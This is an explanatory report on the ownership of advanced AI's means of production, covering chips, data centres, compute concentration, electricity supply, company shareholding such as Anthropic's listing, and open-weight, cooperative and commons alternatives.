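# Who Will Own Advanced AI: Concentrated or Dispersed Ownership, and What Open-Source Development and Voluntary Guilds Can Do

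## What counts as AI's means of production, and what owning them means

Advanced artificial intelligence runs on things that somebody owns. A company that answers questions with AI needs specialised chips, a building to hold them, a great deal of electricity and a trained model, which is the large file of numbers that turns a question into an answer. Training the model also takes data and people who know how to do it. Together these are AI's means of production, a term from nineteenth-century political economy for the land, tools and factories with which people make goods.

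Owners decide who may use AI and on what terms, and they collect the money it earns. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that economists who expect productivity gains from AI assume broad access to powerful and affordable tools. Some observers expect a few firms or states to own nearly everything that matters. Others put their hopes in open-source development, where developers publish models for anyone to run and change, or in voluntary associations of producers and users that resemble older guilds and cooperatives.

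### The layers of AI production

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, divides the AI industry into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. It does not list electricity or skilled staff as separate layers, though every layer needs both.

Chipmaking depends on a chain of companies, which the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* describes. A design firm such as Nvidia lays out the circuits but has no factory. A foundry, usually the Taiwanese company TSMC, manufactures the chips using lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon at nanometre scale. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the kind of machine that the latest chips require.

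Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once rather than in sequence, as an ordinary processor does. The processing capacity they provide is called "compute." Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who holds them, converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

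A data centre houses the chips in racks, cools them and links them by fast networks. Its operator uses the capacity or rents it out as cloud computing. Electricity powers the chips and everything around them. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

In training, a program runs text, images, audio or video through a model and adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of them, to improve its predictions. The finished parameters, also called weights, are the trained model. Skilled people choose the data, design the training run and fix problems during it. A firm can pay these people but cannot own them, and they can leave.

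Some layers are easier to share than others. While one person is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it, so a group that shares chips has to ration them. Chips also become outdated quickly, since designers release new ones every year or two. Weights are a file that a group can share by posting it, and a million people can run copies at the same time, although each of them still needs a machine to run it on.

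### Four parts of ownership

Many legal theorists treat ownership as a bundle of rights that varies from case to case, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) associates with a 1961 essay by the jurist A. M. Honoré. Some theorists object that property is a relation between a person and a thing, and that the bundle view obscures its importance to a free society. Others accept the bundle view but hold that the right to exclude people matters more than the other rights. The bundle view is more useful for AI because different people so often hold the different rights.

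Ownership has four parts that need separate names. Legal title determines whose property a thing is in law, and usually includes the right to sell it. Title can be surprisingly narrow. The economist Gardiner Means pointed out in a footnote to *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931) that Henry Ford, strictly speaking, owned no factories. A corporation owned them, and he and his family owned its shares. Control is the power to decide what the thing does and who may use it. Income is a claim on what it earns. Secure access is the ability to keep using it without depending on someone else's goodwill.

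In 1992, the political scientists Schlager and Ostrom made similar distinctions for fisheries in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*. They separate the rights to enter a fishing ground and take fish from three stronger rights: to set the rules of use, to decide who may enter, and to sell or lease those powers. Alaskan salmon fishers with a permit may fish and may sell the permit, but they do not write the rules, so Schlager and Ostrom call them authorised users rather than owners.

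A firm that rents its chips is an authorised user of somebody else's data centre. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, come close to this. According to Epoch AI's account from early 2026, cloud companies own the vast majority of the compute that both use. These are chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave for OpenAI, and Amazon and Google for Anthropic. A renting firm has no title to the chips, but it decides what runs on them during the contract, controls its own models, and keeps what those models earn after paying the rent. It loses access if its contracts end or its credit runs out. The cloud companies may not have full title either, since outside investors own part of some data centres and lenders take others as collateral.

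Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, has a different mix of rights. The developer normally keeps the copyright, or whatever other legal claim it has, and sets the licence. But the user controls the copy, can alter it, and can usually keep what it helps them earn, and nobody can switch it off remotely. The user has secure access only to that version, and must find the hardware to run it. If the developer doesn't release its next model, the user has no claim on it, and AI advances so quickly that an old model loses much of its value within a year or two.

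A pension saver with an index fund has nearly the reverse. The fund buys shares in every company on a list, including the large AI companies. The saver receives part of the profits but gets no right to use, say, Microsoft's chips. The fund holds the shares, and its manager normally casts the votes.

### Many shareholders, few in control

The saver's position has a long history. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that shareholding in large American companies had spread so widely that the shareholders no longer ran them. According to the underlying figures, which Means had published the year before, the largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad held 0.34% of its stock at the end of 1929, and the twenty largest together held 2.7%. A small shareholder could ignore the annual election, attend and be outvoted, or sign a proxy form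 giving their vote to a committee. Because management chose the committee, it in effect chose its own successors.

Pyramids, like dispersed shareholding, can separate control of a company from ownership of most of it. In a pyramid, one company holds just over half of a second, which holds just over half of a third, so each added layer roughly halves the share of the bottom company that the owner at the top needs to control it. The Van Sweringen brothers invested less than $20 million in such a pyramid and controlled eight railroads with assets of more than $2 billion. Of the 200 largest non-financial corporations, Means classified 44%, with 58% of the group's wealth, as controlled by their managers.

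Those numbers were less reliable than their fame suggests. The legal scholar Cheffins notes in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation* that of the 88 companies the book classed as management-controlled, only 21 were classed that way on direct evidence that no shareholder held 20% or more. At the end of the 1930s, a federal committee with legal powers to demand data re-examined the question and found no centre of ownership control in just 61 of 200 companies. Berle and Means described the trend better than they described their own decade, and Cheffins shows that the pattern had become normal by the 1950s.

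Institutions now hold most American shares, and in principle they could act together. Cheffins thinks index funds mostly reinforce shareholders' old passivity, because their business depends on keeping costs low. Recent votes fit his view. *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (Goswami, 2025) reports that BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, which hold roughly 20% of the US stock market, backed between 8.6% and 14% of the dissident candidates who sought board seats that year.

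Some fund managers have started letting investors choose how their shares are voted. More than 80,000 Vanguard investors chose a voting policy in 2025, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Vanguard Adds $1.4T S&P Funds to Investor Proxy Program* (2025). At BlackRock, clients with $923 billion were using a similar scheme in June 2026, about a tenth of the firm's $8.79 trillion in index equity. Many of those clients pick a ready-made policy from a menu. Millions of people can therefore own the AI companies, in the sense of receiving income from them, while a few hundred executives, founders and fund managers control them.

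### Three measures of concentration

The simplest measure of ownership concentration is the combined share held by the five largest owners, but it doesn't show how that share is divided among them.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) corrects for that by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results, which gives large shares disproportionate weight. It runs from near zero for a market of many small firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. American regulators consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above that, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*.

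The Gini coefficient measures inequality among a set of owners, from 0 when all hold the same amount to almost 1 when one of many holds everything. It equals the average gap between two owners' holdings, divided by twice the average holding. The average gap counts every pair of owners in both orders and also pairs each owner with itself. If two owners hold 25 and 75 chips, the gaps are 0, 50, 50 and 0, which average 25. Twice the average holding is 100, so the Gini is 0.25.

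Three invented chip markets show how far the measures can disagree:

| Market | Shares of all chips (%) | Top five | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 20, 10, 10, 10, and five firms with 4 each | 80% | 1,680 | 0.40 |
| B | 60, 5, 5, 5, 5, and five firms with 4 each | 80% | 3,780 | 0.52 |
| C | 50, 50 | 100% | 5,000 | 0 |

One firm dominates market B, but the top-five share does not show this. Market C is a duopoly, yet its Gini is zero, which means perfect equality. The Gini also depends heavily on who is counted. Adding ninety people who own no chips to market A raises its Gini from 0.40 to 0.94, even though no chips change hands. The HHI therefore suits questions about market power, while the Gini suits questions about how wealth is distributed among people.

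These figures also depend on which part of ownership you count. Epoch AI attributes rented compute to the cloud company that provides it. Counting by user instead would credit OpenAI and Anthropic with many of the chips now attributed to Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

### Degrees of openness

Most people use AI through access that its owner grants by subscription, for a metered fee or for free. They send requests to the owner's servers and get answers back. The owner can raise the price, change the model or close the account, and the user has no copy of the model to keep.

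Open weights let users run a model on a machine of their choice, keep their work private, and fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data. Users still cannot check what data it was originally trained on or rebuild it from scratch. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, released the weights of its R1 model and described the training methods, but withheld the training data. Licences vary too. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither the European Union nor the Open Source Initiative, which maintains definitions of the term, recognises Llama 2 as open source, although Meta published its weights and architecture.

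The Open Source Initiative defines open-source AI as a system that anyone can use for any purpose without asking permission, study, modify and share. The definition does not require developers to publish all their training data, only "sufficiently detailed information" about it. Critics reply that data is to a model what source code is to a program, because the weights encode statistical patterns drawn from it. Defenders of the rule cite privacy, licensing and consent. Some projects exceed the requirement, such as Boltz-1, a biology model from MIT that was released with its training data.

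With each step up this ladder, people gain more control and more secure access, but no chips. Smith and colleagues observe that limited access to compute restricts who can take part even where code and models are open. Someone who cannot afford the training run gains little from the freedom to rebuild a model.

### Guild, cooperative and commons

A guild is an association of producers that sets its own rules of admission and work, and it may hold tools in common. It is voluntary if nobody must join and anyone may leave. A cooperative is an enterprise that its users or workers own and govern, usually with one vote per member. A commons is a resource that a defined community shares and governs by its own rules. Because a guild is a body of people, a cooperative is a business and a commons is a resource, one arrangement can involve all three.

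Schlager and Ostrom describe how the Turkish state leases the Ayvalik-Haylazli lagoon to a fishers' cooperative. To join, a fisher must have lived in one of three neighbouring villages for at least six months and have no waged job. Members patrol the boundary and chase off intruders. The lagoon is the commons, the cooperative is the enterprise that runs it, and the entry rules for working fishers are like a guild's. An AI counterpart might be a group of engineers who admit members by their own standards and jointly run a cluster of chips, with one vote per member.

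The lagoon's fishers can manage it and keep others out, but they cannot sell those rights. Schlager and Ostrom find that people in this position often have enough reason to invest for the long term, although economists have often assumed that people without a right to sell will neglect a resource. The finding may not apply to chip clusters, which need new money every few years, whereas a lagoon replenishes itself.

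"Commons" also invites a confusion that Schlager and Ostrom complain about, where writers use one term both for what a community owns and for what nobody owns. Kostakis and Tympas (2025), in *AI as commons*, call for AI that is openly accessible, collectively maintained and democratically governed. A model that one company trains and posts online meets only the first condition, and its users have no say in its future.

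The question of who will own advanced AI has two parts. The first is a forecast of whether title, control, income and access will gather in a few hands if firms and governments carry on as they are. The second is whether voluntary remedies (open releases, guilds and cooperatives) could prevent this. The answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other. Competition alone might keep ownership dispersed without guilds, and open-source AI might flourish even as a few owners acquire the chips it runs on.

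## Who owns the chips, data centres and companies

Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, the equivalent of 5 million H100s, according to Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Companies seldom disclose how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch infers the numbers from chipmakers' sales, buyers' accounts and analysts' reports.

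### How Epoch estimates the shares

Epoch starts with the chip designers. It uses Nvidia's revenue and average chip prices to estimate how many chips Nvidia sold, then splits them among the buyers. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that roughly half of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. Bloomberg's analysts give a finer breakdown, attributing 19% of Nvidia's total revenue up to January 2025 to Microsoft. About 88% of that total came from data centres, and Microsoft presumably bought no gaming cards, so it accounted for about 22% of data-centre revenue (19 ÷ 0.88).

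Epoch AI then compares these shares with what the buyers spent. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that had still been true in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending, which seems unlikely given how heavily Meta was spending on AI. Epoch therefore raised its estimate of Meta's 2025 share to about 13%.

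It also allows for discounts. Suppose hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else. Each dollar they spend then buys (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. If they make up half the market and get a 10% discount, that is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06.

Epoch counts Google's TPU chips as owned by Google and Amazon's Trainium chips as owned by Amazon, because it knows of no outside buyer who had received any by the end of 2025. It runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and reports the median.

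CoreWeave, a cloud company that mainly rents out Nvidia chips, discloses enough for a partial check of Epoch's estimates. It publishes its power capacity and has published chip counts. Epoch's estimate of its fleet implies revenue of about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave actually took in $5.1 billion. There is no such check on the estimates of the hyperscalers' shares, which rely on a few analysts' figures and a good deal of judgement.

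The estimates leave out Nvidia's unsold stock, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, and the fairly small number of chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. They also count chips weeks or months before anyone switches them on. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. With the error, the five companies' share would have been about 68%, which fits the "about two-thirds" that Epoch AI gave in a newsletter. The same newsletter put the share at the start of 2024 at about 60% rather than 63%, so the share rises with or without the error.

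These figures measure title more closely than the other three parts of ownership, but only loosely. Epoch AI applies no strict legal test and warns against using the data to value companies' assets. For example, it credits xAI, the developer of Grok, with all of the Colossus 2 data centre, although outside investors own part of it.

### How concentrated is that?

Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives the five companies' individual holdings from Epoch's explorer. Adding Epoch's own estimates for CoreWeave and xAI, and taking 20 million H100-equivalents as the world total, gives most of a Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

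| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5 | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5 | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.3 | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0 | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3 | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.8 | 8 |

The squares add up to about 1,265. Chinese companies, smaller clouds and others own the remaining 22%. That share adds almost nothing to the index if hundreds of owners split it, and about 90 if it belongs to as few owners as possible, none of them bigger than CoreWeave. The index therefore lies between roughly 1,265 and 1,360, which American regulators would call moderately concentrated.

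That description is probably too mild for anyone who needs to rent chips, because Meta has no cloud business and Google keeps about half of its AI capacity for itself. Amazon, Google and Microsoft took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). The index for cloud services is therefore at least about 1,500, however the three divide that share. These figures cover all cloud computing, not only AI.

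Figures for the end of 2025 are also going out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the doubling time for newly sold capacity at nine months. At that pace, buyers will acquire more compute in 2026 than in all previous years combined, so the shares at the end of 2026 will depend mostly on who bought during the year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter, half the TPU capacity Google held at the start of the year. Nvidia's accounts contain a small sign of dispersal. In the quarter to January 2026, customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth, and the hyperscalers' share fell to slightly over half.

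Synergy Research Group estimates, as reported by Network World, that hyperscale operators hold 48% of all data-centre capacity worldwide and will hold 67% by 2031. The share on companies' own premises has fallen from 56% in 2018 to 32% now. Hyperscale operators own the buildings for about 60% of their capacity and lease the rest. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the computing equipment, and OpenAI uses it without holding any stake.

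### Owners and users

OpenAI probably used more compute than any other AI developer at the end of 2025, and it owned almost none of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
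| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. DeepMind's range is especially wide because Epoch does not know exactly how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

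OpenAI's figure is better supported than Anthropic's. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips using the power that typical servers draw. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a similar result, 1.64 million H100-equivalents. For Anthropic, Epoch relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing. Cheaper chips or a late surge in capacity could explain the difference.

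These data measure control over use, which OpenAI and Anthropic have only while their contracts with cloud companies last. DeepMind and Meta's laboratory use chips that belong mostly to their parent companies. xAI used to be the only large independent developer that owned most of its compute, but it is now part of the rocket company SpaceX. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

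Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's median estimates. Buyers had acquired about 20 million by then, but some were not yet installed. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, May 2026) estimates working capacity at 16 million if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. The five used 38% of working capacity if installation takes one quarter. The rest probably went to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and systems such as those that choose what appears in an Instagram feed.

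Epoch argues that this could change within a few years. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the total, and their capacity quadruples each year while the total triples, their share grows by a third annually, reaching about 40% after two and a half years and roughly 80% after five. Epoch calls this a naive illustration. Once the two companies use nearly all the world's capacity, they cannot grow faster than chip production allows, and spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output.

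It is uncertain whether they can keep paying for growth. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 144% in the second. But at 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, so Epoch's scenario is still possible. Even in that scenario, the hyperscalers might keep the chips but depend on two very large tenants.

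### Narrower points upstream

Ownership is much more concentrated further up the supply chain. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents in existence, about 65%, and that share alone puts the index for chip design above 4,200. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity the leading designers use. Epoch AI notes that TSMC makes both the advanced wafers counted there and the packaging that joins processors to memory. *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization* credits TSMC with over 90% of advanced AI chips and the Korean firm SK Hynix with around 60% of the fast memory they need, though the chart is anonymous and its exact numbers are uncertain. ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, which gives an index of 10,000.

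Secure access downstream depends on whether ASML, TSMC and their governments are willing to keep supplying. This doesn't give either company ownership of a data centre or a say in which models run there, but their position does limit how fast compute can grow. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, assumes about 700 of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI, they could produce chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts of data centres between 2026 and 2031, compared with about 30 gigawatts worldwide at the beginning of 2026.

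A dominant supplier can have reasons to spread ownership of its chips among more customers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia supports smaller cloud companies, and invests in some of them, to stop a few hyperscalers from dominating the market for its chips. Dozens of these smaller companies may own most of the Nvidia compute that Epoch cannot assign to a named buyer.

### Countries and governments

Estimates of China's share of world compute run from 5% to 11%, mostly because they count different things. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, counting only Huawei's chips and legal imports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates smuggled chips at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, which would bring China's share to about 8%. One sign of the smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025,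 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

A newer Epoch estimate uses customs records to work out where chips end up, regardless of who owns them. By this estimate, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Europe 2031 measures shares in gigawatts and puts China at 11% and Europe at about 5%. This measure overstates China's share of computing power because Chinese chips do less work per watt. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese figures as lower bounds because so much of the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

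China is unlikely to close the gap with its own chips soon. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, but neither the customs records nor the ownership estimates count that compute as theirs.

A chip's location affects which government can regulate or seize it, although location is not one of the four parts of ownership. Nvidia attributed 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025 to "sovereign AI", a marketing term for projects that build up a country's own capacity. Governments generally promote these projects and corporations own them. Europe 2031 lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates and 3.5 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia, although developers may never finish all of them.

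WireScreen, a firm that sells data on companies, reports that the Chinese state invests heavily in chipmaking through an ownership structure that is deliberately hard to follow. It also reports that the US Treasury takes 25% of the proceeds when leading American chips are sold to China, even though it never owned the chips.

### Who holds the shares

Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 shows that investors can have a claim to much of an AI company's income without controlling it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion, with Amazon owning 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. Their stakes were worth about $308 billion at the offer price, but none of their shares carry a vote. The seven co-founders keep control through a single special share held by a company they set up. EconoTimes'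 *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) puts that company's projected share of the votes at 50.1%.

Anthropic's suppliers have also become its shareholders. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC's investment arm agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock alongside the listing, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each. Those shares become ordinary voting shares if their holders sell them. Amazon also has notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if converted into stock, but a cap currently prevents this.

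The listing raised $81.3 billion, equal to about 5% of the company's value. Members of the public can now buy a direct claim on Anthropic's profits. Previously, most could have only an indirect one, through shares in Amazon or Google's parent, Alphabet. Index funds may extend that claim to many more savers. In June, Axios expected SpaceX's listing to give investors a first look at new rules for admitting companies to stock indices (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). But public investors gain little power over Anthropic as long as the founders' company holds a majority of the votes.

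Public companies must also disclose more, and Anthropic's filings show what secure access to compute costs. By November it had committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of compute payments outside that total. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity.

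Anthropic still depends on these companies despite its long contracts. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through their cloud marketplaces and Microsoft's, up from 11% in 2023. All three companies sell competing AI models. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud providers might put their own computing needs, or those of Anthropic's competitors, ahead of Anthropic's.

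Anthropic is also starting to acquire its own infrastructure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, puts its compute commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $269 billion or more, which appears to be less than a third of the total. Much of the rest relates to Anthropic Direct, its dedicated infrastructure. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, and Epoch estimates that the gigawatt due in 2026 amounts to roughly 600,000 chips. That would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

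## Who owns the electricity

The hyperscalers own most of the chips they use, but they buy most of their electricity from suppliers that also serve homes and factories. Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts, or roughly the output of 55 large nuclear reactors. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, about 3% of world demand. AI companies will therefore remain fairly small buyers worldwide. They matter more in the United States, where data centres accounted for about half of the growth in electricity demand in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*.

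### Power plants and utilities in the United States

American electricity has several kinds of owner. The following shares for 2024 come from utilities' filings with the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which the trade body for public utilities compiles in APPA's *2026 Public Power Statistical Report* (2026):

| Owner | Generating capacity | Customers | Number of organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
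| Independent generators | 46% | – | – |
| Investor-owned utilities | 34% | 66% | 174 |
| Public utilities | 10% | 15% | 1,998 |
| Federal agencies | 5% | under 0.1% | 11 |
| Cooperatives | 5% | 13% | 859 |

Investor-owned utilities belong to shareholders and usually have a local monopoly on delivering power. Cities, districts and states run the public utilities, and customers own the cooperatives. Independent generators own power plants but no local wires, and sell their output to utilities and other large buyers. Most customers who don't buy from any of these buy from power marketers, which resell electricity.

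Public utilities and cooperatives serve 28% of customers but own less than 15% of generating capacity, so they buy much of their power from others. Most are also small compared with the amount of electricity AI uses. Half of the public utilities have 2,000 customers or fewer, and only 13 generated enough electricity in 2024 to run a one-gigawatt data centre all year.

Independent generators own a growing share of the country's capacity. Solar and wind made up 70% of the capacity that American companies added between 2017 and 2025, and independents own more than 80% of each. They also own about 90% of the country's large-scale energy storage. This shift changes the kind of owner but not necessarily the number of owners, since some independents are very large companies. The trend among utilities is less clear. EIA's *Investor-owned utilities served 72% of U.S. electricity customers in 2017*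 (2019) gives a higher figure than the 66% above, but the two counts use different methods.

### China and the Gulf

In China, the state owns most of the electricity system. Two central-government companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run nearly all the transmission lines, and state-owned groups also lead in generation. A private Chinese AI company can own its chips and still depend on electricity that the government controls.

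The Gulf monarchies have a similar arrangement, with more outside investment. The Saudi state holds most of the shares in Saudi Electricity Company, and Abu Dhabi's government controls the emirate's main utility, TAQA. Private developers own stakes in many newer plants, but they generally sell the output to a state-controlled buyer. The large AI campuses planned in Saudi Arabia and the UAE will therefore depend on those governments for electricity, whoever owns the chips.

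They will also depend on peace. The IEA notes that data centres have become targets in conflict zones. In a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Josh You argued in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the global build-out but could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

### How AI companies get power

Most data centres prefer to connect to the grid. The utility still owns and controls its equipment, and the AI company gets access at a regulated or negotiated price. That access can be insecure. *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that Amazon has an internal dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk". It tracks transmission bottlenecks, demands to cut consumption, and "use it or lose it" clauses under which Amazon can lose grid capacity if a project misses its deadlines. Replacing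 lost capacity could take years. More than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, storage and large users are waiting for connections worldwide, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*.

Many AI companies also sign power purchase agreements, long-term contracts to buy a plant's output at agreed prices. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate agreements for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The seller still owns the plant, runs it and collects the income, while the AI company gets a claim on the output and protection against price rises. But often the plant feeds a shared grid and the data centre draws from its local utility, so the contract doesn't protect it from a local shortage. Data-centre operators have also made conditional agreements to buy power from small modular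 reactors. These agreements grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts in 2026, but they supply no power until developers finish the reactors.

Slow grid connections have led some American developers to plan gas plants beside their data centres. The IEA expects such plants to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images suggest that work has begun on about a fifth of the American projects. An AI company owns and controls the generators if it buys them, but gets only a dedicated supply if an energy company owns them.

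Independence from the grid is expensive. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas supply needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre's demand. It has to handle an AI data centre's consumption, which can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. The owner still depends on turbine makers, whose orders rose 70% in 2025, and on gas pipelines. Problems with a pipeline permit have held up Oracle's Jupiter project in New Mexico, according to *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, 卜's summary of a Bloomberg column by Chris Bryant.

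Alphabet went further and bought an energy developer, Intersect. It paid $4.75 billion in cash and took on the company's debt in a deal that closed on 10 March 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet Completes $4.75 Billion Acquisition of Intersect Power* (2026). Google already held a minority stake. Alphabet now has all four parts of ownership for the projects it acquired: title, control, income and secure access.

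Alphabet bought Intersect's staff and several gigawatts of energy and data-centre projects that were under construction or in development. Orrick's *Intersect to be Acquired by Alphabet for $4.75 Billion* (2025) explains that the deal excluded Intersect's operating plants in Texas and all of its Californian assets. Intersect's shareholders put the grid-connected power business into a separate company, IPX Power, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Google completes US$4.75 billion Intersect Power acquisition*. Alphabet wanted a faster way to build data centres with their own power and showed little interest in selling electricity to the public.

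Judging by share prices, owners of electricity supply in general have not gained much from AI so far. The IEA found no general boost to energy companies' shares since the launch of ChatGPT, although the shares of turbine makers, electrical-equipment manufacturers and some nuclear companies became more closely tied to AI.

### Could cheap solar spread ownership?

Solar panels and batteries offer the best chance of owning electricity supply on a small scale because they are modular. A household can buy ten panels and add ten more later, but it cannot buy part of a nuclear reactor and run it at home.

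Large owners have most of the cheap solar in the United States so far. Independent generators own 83% of the solar capacity in APPA's figures, compared with 0.4% for cooperatives and 0.3% for public utilities. All the cooperatives' solar together would generate enough, on average, to run a data centre of just over 0.1 gigawatts.

Those figures leave out most rooftop systems, where ownership is more dispersed. However, thirteen companies supply 1.47 million American customers from systems on the customers' premises. These are usually solar panels that the company owns or operates and the customer pays for under a lease or long-term contract, so the customer gets the power but often doesn't own the panels. Other households buy their panels outright.

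How much solar would someone need to run AI at home? Take a server with eight H100 chips. Nvidia rates each chip at up to 700 watts, so the chips alone can draw 5.6 kilowatts, and the whole server about 10. American solar farms produced about 20% of their rated capacity on average in 2024, because of night, cloud and low sun. A server that draws 10 kilowatts around the clock therefore needs 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 kilowatts of panels. The same arithmetic applies to a data centre:

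| | Home server | One-gigawatt data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Constant demand | 10 kW | 1 GW |
| Solar panels | 50 kW | 5 GW |
| Storage for 16 hours without useful sun | 160 kWh | 16 GWh |
| Extra storage for one sunless day | 240 kWh | 24 GWh |

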